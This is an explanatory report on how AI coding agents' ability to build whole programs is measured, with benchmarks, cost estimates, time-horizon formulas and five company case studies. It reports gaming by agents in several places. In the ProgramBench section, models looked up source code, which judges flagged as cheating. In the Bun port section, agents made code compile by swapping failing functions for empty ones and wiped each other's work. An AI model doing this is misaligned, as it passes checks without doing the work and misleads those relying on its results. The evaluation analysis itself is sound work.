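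Some of the tests also seem to be faulty. Anthropic left out 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because the original programs scored below 90% on the hidden tests. It attributes this to flaky tests, which give different results on different runs. Yang and colleagues had already tried to remove such tests, so differences between their set-up and Anthropic's may be partly responsible. In Anthropic's set-up, a perfect copy of any of these 34 programs would have failed under the strict rule. In the remaining tasks, Anthropic ignored any test that the original program failed, which makes its results harder to compare with the official leaderboard.

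Safety measures can also affect the results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers struggled to evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some requests or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%, possibly because the benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering. A ProgramBench score obtained under those conditions would be weak evidence of Fable 5's ability.

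### Converting program size into human effort

Whole programs are easy to score, but timing a person rebuilding one would take weeks or months, so both ProgramBench and MirrorCode rely on estimates of human completion time. Yang and colleagues did no formal human study, but guess that an average ProgramBench task could take an individual or a team days, weeks or even months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest MirrorCode programs would take one engineer weeks to months without AI.

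Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (about 0.5 to 4 person-months) to rebuild gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

Even the bottom of this range, 80 hours, is nearly seven times the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one near-perfect copy doesn't show that an agent would succeed on half of all 80-hour tasks. Rebuilding a program with exact answers always available is also probably easier for an agent than most other work that takes people as long.

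Where nobody has estimated the human time, people sometimes calculate it from the number of lines of code. The best-known method is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects. The basic formula, for small teams doing familiar work, is:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

A program of 100,000 lines, about the size of Carlini's compiler, would therefore need:

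2.4 × 100^1.05 = 2.4 × 125.9 = 302 person-months

That is 25 years of work for one person. The exponent is slightly above 1, so doubling the number of lines a little more than doubles the effort. Boehm's formulas for two more difficult kinds of project give 521 and 904 person-months for the same 100,000 lines. Anyone using COCOMO this way has to decide which kind of project a compiler is, and that choice can triple the estimate.

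The formula looks much too high for a rewrite whose behaviour is already specified. For gotree it gives:

2.4 × 16^1.05 = 44 person-months

At Boehm's 152 hours per person-month, COCOMO's figure is about 6,700 hours. Epoch AI estimates 80 to 680 hours for the same program, so COCOMO's figure is 10 to 84 times as high. Boehm's projects included design, documentation, management and coordination between people. Someone rebuilding gotree alone can skip much of this, and can settle any question about what the program should do by running the original. Programming tools have also improved a lot since 1981.

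If the same correction applied to the 100,000-line program, its 302 person-months would shrink to between 3 and 28 (at 167 hours per person-month). One program is a weak basis for a correction, and Epoch AI's estimate could be wrong. But claiming that an agent did 25 years of work because it wrote 100,000 lines is very likely an exaggeration.

COCOMO also assumes that people wrote the lines. Yang and colleagues found that 207 AI-written programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. From these lengths, COCOMO estimates 2.8 person-months of work for the AI-written version and 7.8 for the original, although the two programs do much the same thing.

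Some of the shorter programs probably lack features, since they could fail up to a quarter of the tests. Some may also be shorter because agents often wrote in Python, which tends to need fewer lines than C or Go. Agents can also write more code than necessary, as Carlini's did. The length of the original program is therefore a better starting point than the length of the agent's copy, but it must still be combined with an estimate from someone who knows what a rewrite involves.

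### Programs the model may remember

Most of the programs in these benchmarks are public, and the median ProgramBench project is about eight years old, so models have probably been trained on their source code. An agent has a large advantage if its model has memorized how a program works, but it would not have that advantage on a company's private software.

Blocking internet access deals with only part of this problem, because it can't remove what a model learned in training. When Yang and colleagues allowed access, a panel of AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs as cheating, mostly because it had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed about borderline cases, such as reading the code of libraries that the program used. Yang and colleagues decided to cut off access completely.

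In another test, agents had to write in a different language from the original. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, as one would expect if those models had been relying on memory, but rose for all three GPT models. The rule pushed agents towards Python, which they may be better at, so the effect of memory is hard to separate from the effect of the language.

Little code exists in the MoonBit language for models to learn from, so they can't easily copy a finished solution from memory. But a model could still translate the approach of a well-known C program from its training data.

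Epoch AI checked its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them. It expects agents to have similar abilities on code they have never seen. The best evidence for this is the agents' success on programs that showed no signs of memorization. Still, a model might remember in general terms how a program is organized, and such a check would miss that.

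Another option is to use recent programs, but any fixed set of them goes out of date. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) introduces E2EDevBench, a set of 50 Python projects dating from early 2024 to early 2025 that was meant to be updated with newer ones. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so the original 50 would no longer be new to it.

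Developers can also train models on this kind of work, as they can on tasks like METR's. Yang and colleagues point out that their method for making ProgramBench tasks, which needs only a program that compiles, can produce training data.

### Exact specifications and maintenance

An agent on ProgramBench or MirrorCode can always find out the right output from a working copy of the program, but few projects start with one. The E2EDevBench paper argues that agents usually have only high-level requirements. For example, a business that asks for a new booking system may not know how the system should handle refunds, and may change its mind after trying the first version.

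Yang and colleagues answer that finding out how the program behaves is part of the test, because the agent has to decide which inputs to try and in what order. This is a useful skill, though requirements are much easier to learn by running an existing program than by asking most customers. In Epoch AI's view, precision makes such difficult tasks fair because the agent has enough information to succeed. ProjDevBench is closer to ordinary work because its agents start from requirements, but those requirements still have to be precise enough for an automatic judge.

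Some valuable projects, such as moving an old program to a new language or implementing a published standard, do have exact specifications. Results from whole-program benchmarks are most relevant to these projects. But ProgramBench and MirrorCode cover only command-line programs, and ProgramBench excludes any that need a live internet service. Neither tests anything like a phone app with a visual design and online accounts.

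Tests of behavior also don't measure how hard a program will be to maintain. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the median AI-written program had 3 files, compared with 15 for the median original. Four models they examined more closely wrote only 10 to 29% as many functions as the original programmers, and the models' functions were longer. Putting most of a program into a few large files can make it harder for people to find and change code later.

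Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-written program could also be far slower than the original and still pass, and they suggest adding limits on speed and memory to future tests. ProjDevBench already includes a code review, and the agents it tested struggled with complex system design, efficiency and managing resources. The review relies partly on a language model, though, so it may not match the judgment of the people who would have to maintain the code. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both end when the agent submits its program, so neither measures how well the agent could add a feature or fix a bug later.

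## Judging reports of large systems built by agents

The largest systems that agents have built come from companies' own projects, not from benchmarks. The companies publish accounts of these projects, usually written by the person who ran them. That person also chose the project, decided when it was finished, and works for a company that sells AI. Such accounts can still be good evidence, but they need more careful reading than test results.

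Five accounts from 2026 are useful examples. In January, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, described how hundreds of agents working at the same time had written a web browser with over a million lines of code. In February, Carlini reported on his C compiler, and Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* described a software product of about a million lines that his team at OpenAI had built without writing any code by hand.

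The other two projects each moved an existing program to a new language. In July, Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explained how he had used agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. In September, Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) described a similar move for the scaffold behind GitHub's coding assistant. The Rust version came to more than 800,000 lines.

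### A checklist

Seven questions bring out most of what a reader needs to know about a project like these:

1. Who wrote the specification, and how detailed was it?
2. Did tests or a working reference program exist before the agents started?
3. How often did people step in, and what did they do?
4. What did the project cost, in tokens and in people's time?
5. Could outsiders build and run the result?
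6. What was missing or broken?
7. How many attempts failed, and would anyone have heard about them?

| System | Size | Human involvement | Tests or reference program at the start | Cost | Working result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million lines | People built the scaffold; agents planned the work and judged progress | Public test suites for web browsers | Trillions of tokens, no price given | Displays web pages, with visible errors |
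| Anthropic's C compiler | About 100,000 lines | One researcher, who kept changing the tests and set-up | Compiler test suites, and GCC for comparison | Just under $20,000 | Builds Linux with some help from GCC |
| OpenAI's internal product | About 1 million lines | Three engineers, later seven, over five months | None | Not given | Hundreds of users inside OpenAI |
| Bun in Rust | 535,000 lines of Zig to translate | One engineer, who monitored the agents for most of 11 days | Bun's own test suite and the Zig version | About $165,000 | In everyday use; 19 known regressions, since fixed |
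| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines | One lead engineer, with teammates, over 14.5 weeks | End-to-end tests and the TypeScript version | About $120,000, plus three weeks of the lead's time | In use, with 135 releases during the move |

The reported sizes are less comparable than they look. Sumner counted 535,496 lines in the original Bun, excluding comments, and the Rust version had about 780,000 lines by the time he wrote about it. A May news item from devtake, *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, gives a figure almost twice Sumner's for what appears to be the same original code.

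### What the agents had to start with

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation of Bun that changed as little behavior as possible, so the old Zig code served as the specification, and the agents could settle almost any question by reading it. He also had an unusually good test suite. It is written in TypeScript, so it works whatever language Bun itself is in, and on Linux it has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Once the agents had a version that ran, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

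The Copilot team had the same advantage. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) notes that existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. The team replaced the old runtime piece by piece in 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), so a mistake in one piece would show up before the next few depended on it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but adds that agents tend to miss behavior nobody wrote down.

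Several of Bun's 19 regressions were of this kind, including two that more than a million checks had missed. The first involved assertions, which are statements that programmers leave in their code to catch mistakes. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose leaves that code out of the version that users get. One assertion contained a call that the program needed, so a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for users in some cases, although it worked in the developers' own builds. In the second, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects hit.

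Web browsers are new code rather than translations, but agents building one get a lot of help from published standards and from public conformance suites that test whether a browser follows them. In early January, the programmer Simon Willison predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and called these suites the "cheat code". Only days later, he wrote about Cursor's attempt in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). The compiler also had existing test suites, as well as GCC as a working reference.

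Only OpenAI's product started from an empty repository with no program to copy. The engineers had to turn user feedback into criteria that an agent could work towards. Lopopolo says progress was slower than expected at first, mainly because the environment was underspecified. For a company that wants a new booking system, his account is much more relevant than the other four.

### What people did

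GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work, while the rest of the team kept adding features. Engineer's Codex reports that Toub put his own time at roughly three weeks, which doesn't include his teammates' time.

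The port of Bun is closer to a one-person project. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write the conclusions down as a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting the full translation. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

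Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began running commands that hid or wiped out each other's unsaved work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked the agents to make all the code compile, and they did it by replacing the functions that had errors with empty ones. He noticed and had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

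Catching this quickly required someone who knew what the code was supposed to do, and Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. So the port is very good evidence of what an expert can do in 11 days with a lot of agents, but weaker evidence of what the same agents would have produced without his supervision.

Carlini's project also had some of this, but less. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) described his agents as running with minimal supervision, though he kept changing their tests. Near the end, for example, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

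Cursor handed more of the management to agents. According to Willison, planners and sub-planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Of the five systems, the browser therefore seems to have had the least human direction while the agents were working. It also has the most obvious faults. But the five projects used different models and built very different programs, so the comparison can't show that having less direction caused those faults.

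At OpenAI, Lopopolo's engineers directed the work from beginning to end, and agents carried it out. The engineers decided what mattered, divided large goals into small pieces, and asked what an agent was missing whenever it got stuck. They didn't have to review every change, and over time they left most reviewing to other agents. But the agents copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results. Eventually they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations.

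The team grew from three engineers to seven over five months, so if everyone worked full-time, they put in between 15 and 35 person-months. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. If so, the agents saved a lot of labor, but supervising them still took more than a person-year.

Some reports are much more explicit about this. Willison (2026) quotes an account of how a developer moved the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, another browser, to Rust. The developer chose what to translate, in what order, and what the new code should look like, and used hundreds of small prompts. He called the work human-directed and "not autonomous code generation". The work took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines of code. A headline could describe this and the port of Bun in nearly the same words, though the Ladybird developer made far more of the decisions.

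Carlini, Sumner and Lopopolo describe how they intervened, but none of them counts the interventions. A log of the time, length and purpose of each intervention would make these projects easier to compare with each other and with tests like METR's, where nobody helps the agent.

### What the projects cost

The three known token bills work out at similar amounts per line of finished code:

| System | Token cost | Lines of new code | Cost per line |
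|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | $20,000 | 100,000 | 20 cents |
| Bun in Rust | $165,000 | 780,000 | 21 cents |
| Copilot runtime | $120,000 | 800,000 | 15 cents |

These figures are a poor basis for budgeting a new project, because the models and their prices differ, and agents that write wordy code would look cheaper. The figures also leave out salaries. Bun's figure covers only the work before Sumner merged the code. Agents have since done 11 rounds of security review on Bun, and a program now searches around the clock for inputs that crash it.

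Cursor gave no price for the browser, but its trillions of tokens allow a very rough estimate. Sumner's agents used 78.6 billion tokens in all. Most of these were cached, which means that the model had processed the same text before and the developer charges much less for it. The average price was:

$165,000 / 78,600 million tokens = about $2.10 per million tokens

At that rate, each trillion tokens would cost $2.1 million. Cursor used a different model and may have had a different share of cached tokens, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low. Even so, the browser probably cost far more than any of the three projects in the table.

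### What outsiders found

The browser's code is public under the name FastRender. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) interviewed the engineer behind it and describes it as the work of thousands of parallel agents. In his earlier notes, reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison found that Google's homepage looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the tab's name was garbled. He still thought his prediction might have been three years too late.

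These are the faults of a real but unfinished browser. Drawing a recognizable version of a web page takes many working parts. But a homepage is a fairly easy test, and a reliable browser would have to handle millions of sites, many badly written, without letting any of them take over the computer.

Chris Lattner's review of the compiler focused more on its code than its output. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes him as generally impressed. Lattner concluded, among other things, that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes designing the code and maintaining it over time more important. The compiler illustrates this well because textbooks have explained compiler design for decades.

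Carlini published the source code and a list of its faults. Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than those built with GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The compiler's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version larger than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that part instead.

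Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. This may be the most informative detail in the five accounts, because it suggests that Opus 4.6 had come close to the largest program it could keep working. A list of missing features, by contrast, can simply mean that the agents ran out of time.

Everyday use is stronger evidence than an inspection. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison checked this on his own computer and found the version number of an unreleased Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. Anthropic owns Bun, so its use of the new version isn't an independent endorsement. But Claude Code runs on many computers, and its users would have complained if the new version had often crashed. Prisma, a database company, found that the new version fixed memory leaks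 and a connection problem it had with the old one, then launched a public test of a product that runs on the new version.

The Copilot runtime is also in everyday use, in GitHub's command-line tool and Microsoft's code editors. Jovanović reports that in GitHub's own benchmarks it was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old runtime when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program, an option users still had to turn on. He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

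Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's product, although a few are testing it. Its hundreds of internal users are a good sign that it works. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years, and nobody else could know yet.

### The attempts that nobody reports

Companies rarely write at length about projects they abandon, and for a short time the port of Bun looked likely to be abandoned. On May 9, when 99.8% of the tests were passing, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" that he would throw all the code away, according to devtake. He merged it five days later. He had not expected the experiment to work, and with a slightly worse model or a slightly less patient engineer, it might have left only a few posts on social media.

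Carlini is more open than most about earlier failures. He had given the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These attempts make the result more convincing because they show the same task going from impossible to mostly possible as the models improved.

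Cursor also reported failures. According to a summary of its *Towards self-driving codebases*, a single agent couldn't cope with building a browser, so the company moved to many agents with different roles. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reports that the best models failed "in predictable ways" on long tasks until the company built a scaffold around those weaknesses.

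*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* also lists other projects in a line each, including a Windows 7 emulator of 1.2 million lines, a copy of Excel of 1.6 million lines, and a tool for Java programmers of 550,000 lines. It gives only their size and the number of changes the agents made. These figures don't show whether the software works, such as whether a user could open a spreadsheet in the copy of Excel.

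To calculate a success rate, someone would have to list the projects before the agents start and then report on all of them. Microsoft did something like this with smaller pieces of work in the main repository of .NET, its programming platform. Of 878 pull requests by GitHub's coding agent, maintainers merged 535, or 61%. Because that figure includes the failures, it can support a prediction about the next pull request of that kind. It can't be applied to the port of an entire program, which consists of hundreds or thousands of such changes that all have to work together.

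The five large projects show that agents can produce systems of this size when an expert chooses a suitable project, good tests already exist, and someone will pay for as many tokens as the work needs. They can't support a similar prediction about the next port. Managers who have all three should take the projects seriously, but those who have none can learn very little from them about their own chances.

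### Why the projects exceed measured time horizons

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand. That is about 6,000 hours of work, 150 times the 40-hour task length that METR measured for the best agents in November.

Nobody timed such a team. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites by people usually overrun. A team expects to need nine months, but others keep adding features to the old program, and the rewrite takes 18 months or more than two years. This suggests that Sumner's estimate could be too low. But he works for the company that makes the model, and estimates of work that nobody will ever do by hand are easy to exaggerate. Even a tenth of his figure, 600 hours, would be 15 times the measured horizon.

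Part of the explanation is that a 50% horizon isn't an upper limit. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and its chance of success falls with task length as slowly as Claude Opus 4.5's did (*b* = 0.41). METR's formula then gives its chance on a 6,000-hour task:

log-odds = −0.41 × log2(6,000 / 40) = −2.96, or a chance of about 5%

With GPT-5's steeper curve, the chance would be about 2%. Both figures stretch the formula far beyond any task METR has tested, so they are only an illustration. But at 5% per attempt, 14 independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one success:

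1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

Many companies are trying to build large systems with AI. Engineer's Codex also mentions large rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, with varying amounts of help from AI. Even if most of these projects failed, a few impressive successes in a year would not be surprising.

Sumner's agents also worked under much better conditions than agents in METR's tests. METR gives an agent no human help, while Sumner corrected his agents whenever they went off course. His agents wrote 690 million tokens of output, over 20 times the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for one attempt. They could also run Bun's tests without limit, so they always had a list of what was still broken.

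Finally, it isn't clear that the port was a single 6,000-hour task. Divided among 1,448 files, 6,000 hours is about four hours per file, which is well within what agents could already do. But the translated parts had circular dependencies, which Rust didn't allow. Once the agents had resolved these, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared, which they had to fix before Bun would start.

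## Deciding whether long projects can be split into short tasks

Most large projects, like the port of Bun, could count either as one long task or as many short ones. If a year of work can be split into about fifty week-long tasks, an agent that can reliably do a week's work might complete a project of any size. If long projects don't divide so easily, agents will need much longer time horizons before they can do them alone.

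### The case for splitting

In March 2026, Cotra argued that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long job splits fairly well, since one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory system. Projects that take years of labor nearly always have teams and milestones. Cotra thinks very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as fixing a simple bug, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture might be.

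If every project can be split into short tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and with good written records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project. Agents can also keep far more detailed records than human teams do, because they are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work.

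Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into short tasks will fully work, because people do better work when they understand the bigger picture, and a list of tickets doesn't capture all of it. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Two months is about 334 hours, more than eight times the 40-hour horizon that METR measured in November. If dividing a project always took a third as long as doing it, which is only a guess, an agent with that horizon would have a 50% chance of dividing a 120-hour project, and a lower chance with anything larger. A person can divide the project instead, as Sumner did for Bun, but then the person has done some of the hardest work.

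METR's definition of a long task excludes the tasks that are easiest to split, such as a thousand separate math problems or a search through a 10-million-word text for a few facts. In its January piece on the method's limits, METR describes the horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", meaning work that has to happen in order. Most software projects fall between a set of unrelated problems and a single chain of steps. If agents succeed at a large project mainly because it can be split into short tasks, its person-months overstate how hard a task they have done.

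Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. Suppose a project takes 20 hours to design, has 20 modules of 40 hours each, and then takes 60 hours to put together:

one person: 20 + 20 × 40 + 60 = 880 hours (5.3 person-months)

a team of 20: 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 hours

With 40 modules and 40 people, the solo time would be 1,680 hours, but the team time would still be 120 hours if joining the modules took no longer. Cotra says team time and solo time have been very similar for METR's tasks so far because the tasks are short, but they could soon diverge. If they did, a small increase in the team time that agents can handle would mean a huge increase in solo time, and the standard time horizon would start to grow faster than exponentially.

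Team time is harder to measure, though, partly because it depends on team size. Timing a whole team would also cost far more than timing one contractor. In practice, joining 40 modules would take longer than joining 20.

### When every part has to work

A calculation from 2025 points the other way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life:

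chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, its chance is:

2^(−10) = 0.1%

METR's logistic formula, with the slope for GPT-5, gives a much higher figure for the same task:

log-odds = −0.56 × log2(10) = −1.86, or a chance of about 13%

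The two formulas differ in how much extra work lowers the chance of success. In Ord's, adding ten hours to a task always reduces the chance of success by the same proportion, however long the task already is. In METR's, each doubling of the length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, so going from 100 hours to 110 reduces the odds far less than going from 10 to 20. METR's formula therefore implies that agents fail less often per hour on the later parts of a long task.

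Ord thought a constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. A constant rate would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. If he was right, splitting a project doesn't by itself make it more likely to succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of fifty week-long tasks would complete the year's work about once in a quadrillion attempts. With an 80% chance on each, it would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. To have a 50% chance of completing the whole project, it would need a 98.6% chance on each task, a much stricter standard than time horizons usually use.

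In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that another researcher's analysis of METR's data had convinced him. It used a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, *k*:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models had lower failure rates at every stage, but their *k* had hardly changed.

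The table shows what each formula predicts.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical agent) | Logistic, b = 0.56 (GPT-5) | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 50 times the horizon | almost zero | 0.07% | 4% | 5% |

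The last row is a year's work for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. Assuming a constant rate now seems to underestimate success on long tasks, but the data don't show which formula should replace it. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in principle. In METR's comparison, the two fitted about equally well. METR's suite also has no tasks over 30 hours, so only models with horizons under three hours have attempted anything ten times as long as their horizon.

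It is also unclear why the failure rate falls. Agents may be fixing some of their own mistakes, or the data may mix easy and hard kinds of task, as Ord suggested in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all projects and 1,000 hours on the rest. At 100 hours, it completes 0.1% of the first kind and 93% of the second. The average is 47%, although the failure rate never falls within any project. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always completed some tasks near its horizon and never completed others, which suggests that a mix of easy and hard tasks is at least part of the explanation. If so, an agent could do very well on long projects overall and still have almost no chance of completing a particular one.

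### What checking changes

Without checks, splitting can make success less likely. In the table, a single agent has a 6% or 13% chance of completing a task ten times its horizon. If ten fresh agents each do a tenth of the task, with a 50% chance each, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.1%.

Tests can change this completely. Suppose they catch every failed part, and agents can attempt each part up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing all fifty parts is:

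(1 − 0.5^10)^50 = 95%

Each part would need only about two attempts on average, so the retries would roughly double the cost. This may be why good tests mattered so much for the compiler and for Bun.

But the result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If they miss one failure in twenty, about 5% of the accepted parts will be faulty, and the chance that all fifty work drops to 9%. Retries also don't help with a part that the agent always fails, so one such part can block the project until someone divides it further or does it by hand. A real project can survive a faulty part, though. Bun's port had 19 known regressions, which people could fix later.

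### One agent against several

Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, has published some of the most impressive results for dividing work between agents. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) compared a single agent with a three-role system on 24 hand-picked tasks that are among the hardest in ProgramBench. In the three-role system, a validator first explored the original program and wrote its own test cases. An implementer wrote the new program without seeing those tests, and an orchestrator turned the validator's findings into instructions and decided when to stop.

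With the three-role system instead of a single agent, the median share of hidden tests passed rose from 57% to 89% for Claude Fable 5, from 45% to 75% for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and from 49% to 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the largest gains was on gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images. A single Fable 5 agent wrote 17,000 lines, passed 36% of the tests, and stopped because it judged the program finished. The three-role system wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90%, but took 13 times as long and used 14 times as many credits.

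These results come from Factory, a vendor that is building the same structure into its product. Each figure comes from a single run, and six of the Fable comparisons used Claude Opus because safety measures had blocked Fable. Some scores fell, including GPT-5.6 Sol's score on lnav, a program for reading log files, which went from 44% to 21%. The system did not divide the programming itself between roles, and the implementer used 97% of the credits spent on gdal. The results are therefore better evidence for independent checking than for splitting a program into parts.

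Luan argues that budget didn't explain the difference, because every agent working alone chose to stop. But perhaps a single agent would have done nearly as well if someone had told it to keep checking. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) of the University of Illinois tested this idea independently. They compared an agent working alone with one that could start subagents, which are separate agents with their own conversations. They used 30 randomly chosen tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, where agents build a Python library from a written specification.

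| Benchmark and model | Hidden tests passed, one agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains are small, and a single task accounts for more than half of the gain in the last row. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task typically differed by about 7 points. The single agent did as well or better at equal cost.

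Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points but nearly quadrupled the cost. Adding one sentence to a single agent's prompt, telling it to explore the original program thoroughly first, raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by only 50%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents added just 2.8 points and the extra sentence didn't help, probably because that model already worked longer before stopping. Much of the benefit of subagents therefore seems to come from checks that a single agent could do itself.

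Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks for many hours and told the agents to continue whenever they stopped. At equal cost, GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better with subagents on one task, about the same on another, and worse on the third. The task it did better on was delta, a program for viewing differences between files. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its version in one file, while the agent with subagents used 22 files, so dividing the code may have helped. A control run suggested that the instruction to split the work into modules and test each one explained at most a quarter of the lead that the agent with subagents had after four hours.

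Subagents did worse on one task, solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, which is also one of Factory's 24 tasks. Factory's three roles raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on solar from 50% to 74%. In the Illinois study, a single agent reached 66% just by continuing to work and compare its program with the original. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but continued work probably accounts for a good part of Factory's gain on this task.

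Studies of other kinds of work also found limits to the value of teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper that tested 260 combinations of models, teams and tasks, reports that coordination helps less once a single agent is already good, and that errors spread more without a central check. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens, though it didn't test coding.

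One result from Illinois supports Cotra's argument. After a single agent's progress had slowed, Lyu and colleagues gave its code to a new session with no conversation history. In all six comparisons, the new session progressed faster in the first hour than the old one did when it continued. An agent can evidently take over a program from its files and notes without remembering how the program was written. But these runs lasted hours, and the agents could always consult the original program. A project of many months would need far more handovers, often without such a reference.

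### Where splitting fails

Unclear interfaces between the parts are one cause of failure. When Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. This missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the team's version failed and a single agent's version passed.

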